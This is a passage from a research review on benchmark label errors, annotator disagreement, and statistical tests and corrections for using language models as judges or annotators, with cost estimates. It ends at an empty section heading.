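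*Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 questions from academic experts, and all three causes of disagreement appear in it. Reviewers didn't have to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes, so some mistakes were bound to get through. Outside experts carried out two audits of 200 questions each, in which the question's author could reply to objections. After the second audit, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, but it would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. Some lone dissenters were evidently missing something. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the answer.

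An unclear rule also caused problems. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, and Phan and colleagues had to explain this to reviewers who might otherwise have looked for a perfect answer.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole exam. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up 73% of the exam, but their original answers were not necessarily wrong. Some revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scoring, and the reviewers could not settle the uncertain questions. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, reviewers judged 37% of the answers incorrect and left about 4% undecided. Among those in physics, engineering and the humanities, they left roughly two-thirds to three-quarters undecided. This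 difference is partly due to the procedure, because Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in fields where they thought people could reliably check an answer.

A correction can also hide an ambiguity. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a second model accepts or rejects them. One exam question was how often the second model would accept if the two models were identical. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because a graphics chip performs the two calculations in slightly different ways. The auditors changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical value. Both answers are defensible unless the question specified theory or practice.

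| Benchmark | Items examined | Result | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | All four tiers | Errors in 42% | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, which o3 often failed | 59.4% faulty | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, after a filter screened them all | 200 or 249 broken | 27% or 34% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Phan and colleagues) | A sample of 200 | Experts disagreed with 15.4% | About 15% |
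| Humanity's Last Exam (Zhai and colleagues) | All 2,500 | 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain | 46% revised, 28% uncertain |

### How the choice of items changes the error rate

The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified is the highest figure in the table mainly because OpenAI audited tasks that a model kept failing. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong labels, and a model knows the right answer to 90% of them. The model fails 95 of the 950 correctly labelled questions. It also fails all 50 mislabelled questions, assuming its mistakes never match a wrong label. Auditors who examine only these 145 failures will find wrong labels in 34% of them, although the rate for the whole benchmark is 5%. If the next model knows the right answer to 98% of the questions, it has only 69 failures, and the apparent error rate rises to 72% on the same benchmark.

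Benchmark makers create the same problem when they favour questions that models fail, as with SimpleQA Verified. A short-answer question could enter Humanity's Last Exam only if every model tested got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one got it right.

Some of a model's apparent failures are grading errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates out cases where the model's answer and the reference answer are both right but an automatic grader fails to recognise that they are equivalent. Its "benchmark error" category combines wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and missing assumptions. A developer can't tell from a single rate for all three whether to correct the reference answer, rewrite the question or drop it.

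Auditing only the tasks that models fail also misses labels that are too lenient. In SWE-bench Pro, the problem the engineers reported most often was weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. They found weak tests in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' review found them in 4.1%. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, these models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. They may be passing some of these from memory. On the older benchmark, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail that was missing from the instructions but appeared in the software's release notes.

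An audit is therefore sounder if it also includes items that models get right. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, reviewed the questions that its 21 models answered correctly least often and most often. But all the reviewers came from the same group of institutions as the question writers, and some may have known who wrote which questions.

### What models contributed to the audits

Models are good at finding suspicious labels because they can attempt every question, while people can check only some. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question in Humanity's Last Exam up to eight times, then compared the results with the official answer. Models also proposed repairs, but experts chose the final version.

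On its own, a model's disagreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged questions where at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the official one. An automated verifier judged the official answer correct in 65.4% of these cases and wrong in 23.8%. Two people checked a sample of 50 of its verdicts. Models often make the same mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that when two models were both wrong about an image, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with the 26% to 27% expected from matching answers at random.

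Human reviewers may be too ready to confirm a flag. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. They formed their own opinion before reading the automated analysis, but they had reason to expect a fault. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a study of systems that turn questions into database queries, used a better design. Two experts reviewed suspect reference queries alongside a comparison group without knowing which were which, and a third reviewer settled their disagreements. The reviewers confirmed 40 of the 73 suspect queries as defective.

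Higher scores after a correction don't prove that the correction was right. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on text questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or the answer. Some of this rise came from how the labels were selected, because the models' own answers had helped to identify which ones to change. The expert review reduces the risk that the auditors simply replaced the official answers with the models' answers, but doesn't remove it, particularly if a model's confident solution persuaded the reviewers.

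Statistical methods may help to separate errors from ambiguous items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranks items by how likely they are to be mislabelled. Items without a stable best answer, such as those with duplicate options, were concentrated towards the bottom of the ranking. The audit also found that mistakes in older datasets had passed unchanged into newer ones, sometimes across many generated variants of a question. When two benchmarks have the same answer to a question, it may therefore have been carried over from one to the other.

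### When people and models disagree about the same texts

No check comparable to rerunning a program or reworking a proof can settle whether a speech contains moral rhetoric, so Nakamura and colleagues looked at where disagreements occur. If models make mistakes of their own, they should often disagree with people about texts that people agree on. If the texts or the rules are ambiguous, people and models should have trouble with the same texts.

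The comparison used one yes-or-no question and 100 random texts from each of 14 political science studies. Thirteen of the studies came from three leading journals. The three authors added the fourteenth, on whether speakers at the United Nations treat climate change as a security threat, as a hard case because models had probably seen the concept less often. They labelled all the texts themselves without discussing them. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), and 165 crowd workers used the same codebooks. Half of each worker's 20 texts were the ones on which the models agreed most, and the other half were the ones on which they agreed least.

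The table splits the studies by how well the three coders agreed. The agreement scores in the first two rows are Krippendorff's alpha, and the second row leaves out Mistral 7B, which did worse than the others.

| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coders with one another | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with coders | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
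| Models match the third coder when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match the third coder when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Model disagreement when the coders are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Model disagreement when the coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The last two rows use Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the 13 models that answer yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and reaches 0.5 when they divide evenly. It is 0.14 when one model disagrees with the rest and 0.26 when two do. Average impurity was about three times as high on the texts that split the coders, but even there it was close to the value for an 11–2 vote. A team that relied on model disagreement to find ambiguous texts would miss those to which the models all gave the same label.

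The crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the coders and the models. Their disagreement score was 0.10 higher on texts that split the coders than on texts where the coders were unanimous, and 0.14 higher on texts where model disagreement was highest than on texts where it was lowest.

These results are good evidence that disagreement between a model and a person is often not the model's fault alone. They are weaker evidence of ambiguity, because a difficult text with one correct reading, such as a long sentence with a double negative, could also divide everyone. The fourth row of the table suggests that some of the splits were of this kind. With a yes-or-no label and three coders, whenever two disagree, the third must be in the majority. The models therefore sided with the coders' majority on about two-thirds of the split texts. If both answers had been equally reasonable,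 and the models had chosen between them independently of the coders, the figure would have been closer to half. On some of these texts, the coder in the minority may have been wrong.

### What a clearer codebook changed

Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one of the codebooks to test whether its rules had caused the disagreement. The task was to decide whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics, and the coders had agreed on only 64% of the texts, with an alpha of about 0.27. The new version defined the terms more clearly, stated what to include and exclude, and explained how to treat mixed cases. When the same three people labelled the same texts again, alpha rose to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders, but two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than before, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for them to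 follow.

The coders had written the new rules and had already seen the texts, so some of their improvement could come from a shared understanding that the codebook doesn't contain. The models had only the codebook, and most of the recent ones improved too, which suggests that the wording itself helped. But this was a single task, and an alpha of 0.64 leaves plenty of disagreement. Some concepts may also be harder to clarify. The coders agreed 53% of the time on whether a text used emotive rhetoric, which was no better than chance.

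Most of the study's other limits concern the human benchmark. The coders had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably have agreed more and set a higher standard for the models. The samples were small, and positive labels were rare in some of them, so the alphas are imprecise. Nakamura and colleagues wrote the codebooks from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, although they checked its work. They got similar results on three studies with original, more detailed codebooks. Where they could compare the coders' labels with those of the original annotators or subject experts, they found no systematic sign that the coders disagreed more with them than with one another.

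They advise new projects to label a small random sample by hand, fix the codebook, and then run several models on further texts. People should review the texts on which the models disagree and revise the rules until clearer wording no longer helps. They also advise leaving out models that agree with people much less than people agree with one another, since those models' disagreements may only reflect poor reading.

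### Reporting a range for ambiguous texts

Some texts will remain ambiguous, and forcing each one into a category makes the final statistics look more certain than they are. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead. Suppose 60% of texts are clearly positive, 30% are clearly negative and 10% are ambiguous. If every ambiguous text counts as negative, the positive share is 60%, and if every one counts as positive, it is 70%. The true share lies somewhere between the two. In general, the range is:

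share clearly positive ≤ true share ≤ share clearly positive + share ambiguous

If the range is 60–70% one year and 65–75% the next, the true share may not have changed at all.

Researchers can estimate the share of ambiguous texts without reading the whole corpus. Suppose models disagree enough to flag 800 of 10,000 texts, or 8%. The researchers read a random 500 and judge 50 ambiguous, but the models' disagreement had flagged only 40 of the same 500. The undercount is 10 in 500, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 10%. The full method makes this correction text by text, because the result also depends on whether the missed texts had positive or negative labels.

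Researchers should treat a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a reasonable alternative label, because overlooking an ambiguous text can make the range too narrow, while calling a clear text ambiguous only widens it. The basic formula also requires the labels on clear texts to be correct. If every annotator believes the same false claim, nobody will mark the affected texts as ambiguous, and the range may exclude the true figure.

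The same arithmetic works for questions that have one correct answer nobody has confirmed. Suppose a model correctly answers half of the 1,811 settled questions in Zhai and colleagues' version of Humanity's Last Exam. It scores 50% if the 689 uncertain questions are left out, but its true accuracy on the full exam could be anywhere from 36% to 64%.

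## When does agreement with humans justify replacing them?

When annotators can reasonably choose different labels for a text, nobody matches the majority label every time. If a team reports only that its model judge agrees with the majority label on 85% of items, readers can't interpret that figure without knowing how often one person matches the others. Omar and colleagues point out that this rate depends on the task. If it is 97%, the model disagrees with the group five times as often as a person does, but if it is 80%, the model agrees with the group more often than another annotator would.

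Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured human agreement on two datasets by comparing each annotator with the rest. On PandaLM, where judges choose the better of two answers, the best model's kappa was 0.753 and the human figure was 0.920. On 200 graded answers to technical questions, the best model's kappa was lower, at 0.620, but it exceeded the human figure of 0.562.

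Comparing a model judge's agreement rate with the human rate can mislead, because a judge can match that rate and still often disagree with experts on the cases where they agree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) used a model judge to classify how chatbots reply when a user challenges their answer, including whether they keep, soften, drop or replace their claim. On that task, the judge agreed with an expert on 70.9% of 320 replies, and two experts agreed with each other on 69.0% of 100. But among the replies in the sample of 100 that both experts labelled the same way, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. That figure rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the four labels into two, so most of the judge's errors concerned degree.

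### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with people into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara label the same 100 claims, and so does a model:

1. Leave Anna out. For each claim, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as Anna, and the share who gave the same label as the model.
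2. Credit the model if its share is at least as high as Anna's, and credit Anna if hers is at least as high as the model's. A tie credits both.
3. Calculate the proportion of claims credited to each, ρ_model and ρ_Anna.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from Anna's proportion because the model is cheaper. The model wins if a t-test shows that ρ_model is significantly greater than ρ_Anna − ε.
5. Repeat the test with Ben left out, then Clara, and correct for the extra chances of a false win.
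6. Accept the model if it wins against at least half of the annotators, which here means two of the three.

Suppose the model and Anna tie on 80 claims, the model fits the other annotators better on 8, and Anna fits them better on 12. Then ρ_model is 0.88 and ρ_Anna is 0.92, a deficit of 4 percentage points with a standard error of about 4.5. An ε of 0.2 allows a deficit of 20 points, so the model wins easily, with 16 points to spare. An ε of 0.1 leaves only 6 points to spare, which could be due to chance, so the model loses. A model can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces, and the result can depend on ε.

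Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves the most money. They accept other values if the researcher can justify them. Their suggested values give a model the most leeway where the human labels are most trustworthy. In their data, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05, so a team should fix the value before seeing the results.

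The experiments covered ten datasets and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. Results in the paper's first version show that a higher raw score did not always mean a pass. Gemini 1.5 Pro narrowly passed on a task with 16 possible links between pairs of words, although it matched the majority on only 39% of items. The crowd workers on that task agreed with one another 33% of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of comparisons between chatbot conversations but failed against three experts, even with a larger allowance.

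Passing on one question is also weak evidence that a model will pass on another. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

Rare labels are a problem for this test, as they are for kappa. When experts rated whether summaries were consistent with their source, they gave the top score of 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave mostly fives and passed, although its ratings across all aspects of the summaries correlated at only 0.12 with the experts'. Stronger models gave a 5 about 30% of the time and failed. Calderon and colleagues take this to show that the test captures how people use the scale. But a program that gave every summary a 5 would do well for the same reason, and would never find an inconsistent one. Calderon and colleagues also offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, which a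 team looking for errors should prefer.

The test needs at least three competent annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, or more when ε is small. If the annotators are inconsistent, the model will probably fail the test, which can be a sign of a bad codebook. The version for projects with a single expert is easier to abuse. It tests whether the model or non-experts come closer to the expert's labels, so a team can make the model look good by choosing poor non-experts.

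### Swapping one label in a panel

The alternative annotator test also requires the same people to label every test item. Crowd workers often stop after a few, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. Of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected, 11 didn't meet the requirement. Their AltRA-Test, which they designed with all three creators of the earlier test, needs several human labels per item but not the same annotators throughout:

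1. Draw items at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. Draw three human labels for each item.
3. Make a copy of this panel in which the model's label replaces one of the three.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha, and add a margin of 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).
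6. Repeat this hundreds of times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin lets the model increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If the human alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha may be up to 0.04 lower. If people almost always agree and their alpha is 0.90, the mixed panel's may be at most 0.01 lower.

Omar and colleagues set the margin with simulations in which they knew the correct labels. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of simulated models that were more accurate than the simulated people, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it still accepted 88% of the more accurate models.

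On the real datasets, 18 models passed 71 of 201 attempts (35.3%) with a prompt that told them to reason first. When each model could use the best of up to five prompting methods for it, passes rose to 95 (47.3%). The second figure is somewhat inflated, since a model with more attempts has more chances to pass by luck. The dataset usually mattered more than the model. Every model passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on four datasets, including one on hate speech. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method.

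One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has both human labels and known correct answers, because people had to name the object in a photograph. The average person was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is the best evidence that the test works outside simulations, but it comes from a task where people rarely share misconceptions, whereas they often share them about historical or medical claims.

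Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Below 0.1, a model that answers at random can pass, because there is almost no agreement for it to reduce. A model can also pass overall but agree poorly with a minority group. Four models passed on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, but only one passed with every demographic group. The other three failed with Latinx annotators. The most serious limit for factual labels is that the test cannot detect errors that the model shares with people.

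### Errors in one direction

Both tests measure how well a model fits a group of people overall, but a study's conclusion can depend more on where the errors fall. Suppose two newspapers each publish 1,000 articles, 40% of them hostile to the government. A human coder mislabels 10% of the articles, but her errors cancel out within each paper, so she finds 40% for both. A model labels the first paper perfectly but wrongly marks 100 of the second paper's articles as hostile. Its labels give 40% and 50%, a difference far too large to be chance. The model is more accurate than the coder, at 95% against 90%, but only its labels produce a false difference between the papers.

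Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels change the conclusions of social science research. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human labels. The conclusion was wrong for about 31% of the hypotheses with the best models and for half with small ones. Missing a real difference was a more common error than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion was 5% for detecting humour but above 65% for some models on political ideology.

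A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing among the tested models and a handful of prompt wordings. Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant result this way for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no effect. Where there was a real difference, they could reverse it in 68.3% of cases. In the manifesto example, a reversal would make Labour look further right than the Conservatives.

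Some of the 31% isn't due to directional bias. Error rates approached 70% for results close to the usual threshold for significance, and a second team of human coders would presumably have changed some of those results too. But the study gives little reason to think that a high agreement score protects a conclusion. The model's accuracy accounted for only 8% of the variation in risk that the researchers could explain, and agreement among the human annotators did not correlate with the risk. A team should therefore also compare the model's errors across the groups it wants to study. In the newspaper example, a few hundred hand-labelled articles from each paper would reveal the problem, and the team could use them to correct the estimate statistically.

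### How many votes a panel of models is worth

AltRA-Test replaces one label in three, so a pass doesn't show that models can supply all three. If models do supply all three, the value of the extra votes depends on how correlated their errors are. The error correlation, r, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if all the models are wrong on exactly the same items.

The average of n independent votes has a variance of v / n, where v is the variance of one vote. If every pair of votes has a correlation of r, the variance is v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. Setting this equal to the variance of an average of independent votes gives the effective number of votes:

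effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five votes and an r of 0.7, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.7), or about 1.3.

| Error correlation | 3 votes count as | 5 votes count as | 100 votes count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

However many votes a team collects, the effective number can't exceed 1 / r.

Yang and colleagues measured the correlation by asking the same model to judge the same pairs of answers several times, with enough randomness for its verdicts to vary. The correlation between runs of the same model was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models of different sizes and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

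Extra votes barely changed the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model, which was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is a poor example of correlated errors reducing the benefit of extra votes, because adding independent voters who are wrong more often than right makes the majority less accurate. The predictions for all the single-model panels are better evidence. A formula that assumed independent errors typically missed a panel's real accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points, while one that included the correlation missed by less than one.

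With that second formula, if five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, their majority vote is right on 80.7% of items. If their errors were independent, it would be right on 94.2%.

### When a different kind of judge makes the same mistakes

A natural remedy is to combine judges that work differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests this with Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each permitted answer and writes no explanation. The paper compares Jev with three language models that reason before they answer: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The main tests use seven sets of essays, dialogues and answers that people had rated on a scale.

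The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each set, 84 in all. The three language models judged the same items, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. That baseline is high because the judges share tendencies, such as marking more harshly than people, that would often lead them to the same wrong score anyway. The language models also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors of a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, compared with 47.9% expected under independence.

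Other judges are probably most likely to share very confident errors. But when Rao and Callison-Burch looked at all of Jev's errors, the language models still repeated them more often than independent judges would have on every set, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six sets and 9 on the seventh. Panels of several judges were never significantly better than the best single judge.

An "error" here means a departure from the average human rating, which may itself be unreliable. On the sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items that had divided the raters. The researchers gave the judges their own version of the scoring rules, while the raters had followed each dataset's original instructions, so some shared errors may come from a rule that the judges were not given. This matters less for errors on items where the raters were unanimous, but there were only ten of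 those.

### Agreement between models as a first screen

Correlated errors also make agreement between models a less reliable sign that a task suits them. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, gave six models ten tasks that programmers had already done, such as rating a summary of a piece of code. On one task, deciding whether a variable's name suits its value, agreement was 0.52 among people and 0.49 between people and models. Across the tasks, models agreed with people more when the models agreed more with one another. Ahmed and colleagues therefore suggest running several models before hiring anyone, to find out whether a task suits models.

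Checking whether models agree with one another is a sensible way to rule a task out, because models that contradict one another can't all match people. Their agreement is a much weaker reason to replace human annotators. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets, so a team that relied on that agreement would have overrated the judges.

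Ahmed and colleagues also used a model's confidence to decide which items to give it. When rating whether two code summaries were similar, a model could do half of one annotator's work without a statistically significant change in agreement. Confidence is a riskier guide to whether a label is correct, since the language models were most likely to repeat Jev's errors when Jev was most confident.

### People share errors too

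Defenders of model labels can reply that people's errors aren't independent either. Annotators read the same websites, learn the same misconceptions and misread the same ambiguous rule. The objection is fair against any argument that compares real models with ideal, independent people. Yang and colleagues measured correlations for models but not for people on the same items.

On five of Rao and Callison-Burch's six datasets with several raters, Jev and the three language models agreed with one another more than a human rater agreed with the average of the other human raters. This fits the view that people's judgements vary more, but doesn't settle the question, because agreement includes shared correct answers as well as shared mistakes, and some of the human variation may be carelessness.

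A direct comparison would need several hundred claims with verified answers, chosen without regard to who gets them wrong. At least five people, working without chatbots, and five different models would each label every claim separately. Researchers could then measure how strongly errors correlate between two people, between two models, and between a person and a model. They could also check how often panels of each kind reach the verified answer.

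The panels' accuracy matters more than the correlations. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time and people's errors have a correlation of 0.2. By the same formula as before, a majority of five people would be right on about 87% of the claims. Five models with an error correlation of 0.7 could match that only if each was right nearly 87% of the time on its own, but then a single model would do almost as well as all five. If people's errors were as correlated as the models', the human panel would lose its advantage, and the better choice would be whichever kind of annotator is more accurate individually. A mixed panel could beat both if people and models tend to be wrong about different claims.

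## What a reliable result costs in money and time

A team that knows which kind of annotator is more accurate still has to be able to afford it. The price of a label covers one judgement by a person or a model, but most teams want an estimate, such as the share of a chatbot's claims that are true, with a margin of error they can defend. Ten thousand cheap labels with an unknown bias don't provide that, and measuring the bias requires trusted labels.

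### What one label costs

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg, 2025) reports that, at November 2025 prices, scoring 25,000 chatbot answers cost $55 with GPT-5 ($0.0022 per answer) and $3.50 with GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller OpenAI model ($0.00014 per answer). The GPT-5 price is close to what Gilardi and colleagues paid for each ChatGPT label in 2023. It is also close to the price in *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models*, where the researchers spent about $0.20 to have GPT-3.5 Turbo evaluate 86 clinical letters, or about $0.0023 per letter. The tasks differ, but the price of a simple judgement seems to have changed less than model quality.

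These prices are for a single call on a text the model already has. A model that has to find and read its own evidence costs far more. DeepFact-Eval, for example, costs $1.16 per claim, about 500 times the GPT-5 price.

The price of human annotation depends on hourly pay and how long the task takes. Unell and colleagues cite a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, about five times what GPQA's experts earned.

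Croxford and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, compared how model judges and physicians rated AI-written summaries of patient records on nine qualities, such as accuracy and organisation. According to *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, OpenAI's o3-mini took 22 seconds per summary and the physicians took about 10 minutes. The model's scores agreed well with the physicians', with an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement.

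At $100 to $500 an hour, the ten minutes a physician spends rating one summary cost $17 to $83. Model judges also require physician time, since the study used 160 summaries to develop them and 40 to test them. If one physician spent ten minutes rating each of those 200 summaries, the work took about 33 hours, and a judge would have to rate roughly another 200 before it saved any physician time. Developing a judge is therefore worthwhile for a hospital that produces thousands of summaries, but not for a single study of 100.

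### What it costs to trust the labels

Suppose a team wants trustworthy human labels for 1,000 claims. Three annotators each earn $20 an hour and spend two minutes on each claim, so one label costs $0.67. They disagree on 15% of the claims, which go to an expert who earns $100 an hour and needs ten minutes for each. Each annotator first trains for 33 hours, the minimum that new staff at the Global Terrorism Database need.

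| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 3,000 at $0.67 | $2,000 |
| Adjudication | 150 claims at $16.67 | $2,500 |
| Training | 3 people for 33 hours at $20 | $1,980 |
| Total | | $6,480 |

The wages are only illustrative, and the table leaves out platform fees and the supervisor's time. Even without those costs, each finished claim costs $6.48, almost ten times the price of one label. A larger project spreads the training cost over more claims, but the cost of adjudication grows with the number of claims. Adjudication already costs more than all the ordinary labels combined, although it covers only 15% of the claims.

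One GPT-5 verdict on each of 10,000 claims would cost $22 at Landesberg's price, and five runs would cost $110. Repeated runs show how much the verdicts vary, but they add little accuracy because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Validation would cost about 40 times as much as a single run. Having people label 200 of the claims to the standard above would cost $900, or $4.50 per claim, including adjudication but not annotator training.

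The cost of revalidation depends on what has changed. If the provider replaces the judge, the team can run the new version on the same 200 claims for $0.44, since the human labels are still valid. Evaluating a new chatbot involves new claims, so people have to label a new sample. The team also needs new labels if it has used the old ones to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge will then score higher on those claims than on others.

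### Prediction-powered inference

The human labels that validate a judge can also correct its results. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to do this. For an average, such as the share of claims that are correct, the method is simple:

corrected estimate = model's average on all items + average of (human label − model label) on the checked items

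Suppose a model calls 82% of 10,000 claims correct. People check a random 200 of them, with these results:

| | People say correct | People say incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model says correct | 144 | 16 |
| Model says incorrect | 6 | 34 |

On these 200 claims, the model labels 80% as correct and people label 75% as correct. The model wrongly accepts 8% of the claims and wrongly rejects 3%, so it overestimates the share that are correct by 5 percentage points. Subtracting those 5 points from 82% gives a corrected estimate of 77%.

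The margin of error has two sources. The difference between the human and model labels varies from claim to claim, and the team has seen it on only 200 claims. The model's own average also varies, but over 10,000 claims this hardly matters:

standard error = √(variance of the differences / 200 + variance of the model's labels / 10,000)

The difference is −1 on 8% of the claims, +1 on 3% and 0 on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.11 − 0.05², or 0.1075. The variance of the model's labels is 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.148. The standard error of the combined estimate is therefore about 2.35 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would give an estimate of 75%, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or 3.1 points. The team would need about 340 human labels to reach 2.35 points without the model. The model's labels therefore replace about 140 human labels, which would have cost $630 at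 $4.50 each.

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 82% | 81.2% to 82.8% |
| 200 human labels alone | 75% | 69.0% to 81.0% |
| Both | 77% | 72.4% to 81.6% |

The interval from the model's labels alone is the narrowest, but it doesn't account for the model's bias. Labelling more claims with the model would narrow this interval without moving it towards the right answer. It would also barely improve the corrected estimate, whose standard error can't fall below 2.3 points unless people check more claims.

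The checked claims must be a random sample of the claims the team wants to measure. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the model's predictions must be independent of the checked data, so the team can't tune the judge's prompt on the same 200 claims. The method also treats the human labels as the truth, so the corrected estimate includes errors from any misconception that people share.

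The method corrects the average but not the individual labels. About 11% of the model's 10,000 labels still differ from the ones people would give, and outside the checked sample, nobody knows which ones. A corrected average is enough for a benchmark score, but it doesn't help a team that wants to train a model on the labels.

### Giving the model the right weight

If the model's labels are poor, the differences can vary so much that the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) avoids this by giving the model's labels a weight, λ, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means using the original method. In the worked case, the best λ is about 0.74. The estimate is then 75% + 0.74 × (82% − 80%), or 76.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The 200 human labels therefore give about the same precision as 380 would without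 the model.

An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator from medical testing, uses the model's error rates to estimate θ, the true share of correct claims. In the checked sample, the model accepts 144 of the 150 correct claims (96%) and 16 of the 50 incorrect ones (32%), so it should accept 0.96θ + 0.32(1 − θ) of all claims. Setting this equal to its observed acceptance rate of 0.82 gives a θ of 78.1%.

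Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimator is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples. By their formula, its standard error here is about 3.2 points, so the team would get a slightly more precise estimate by ignoring the model. One reason is that the team has only 50 incorrect claims from which to estimate how often the model accepts such claims.

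The Rogan–Gladen estimator has an advantage when the checked claims come from a different source than the claims being evaluated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that it can remain unbiased even if the two sets have different proportions of correct claims, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. The paper also gives a way to divide the checks between correct and incorrect items to narrow the confidence interval. The weighted version of prediction-powered inference is normally the better choice for a team that can check a random sample of its own claims.

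### Why a judge often can't save more than half the labels

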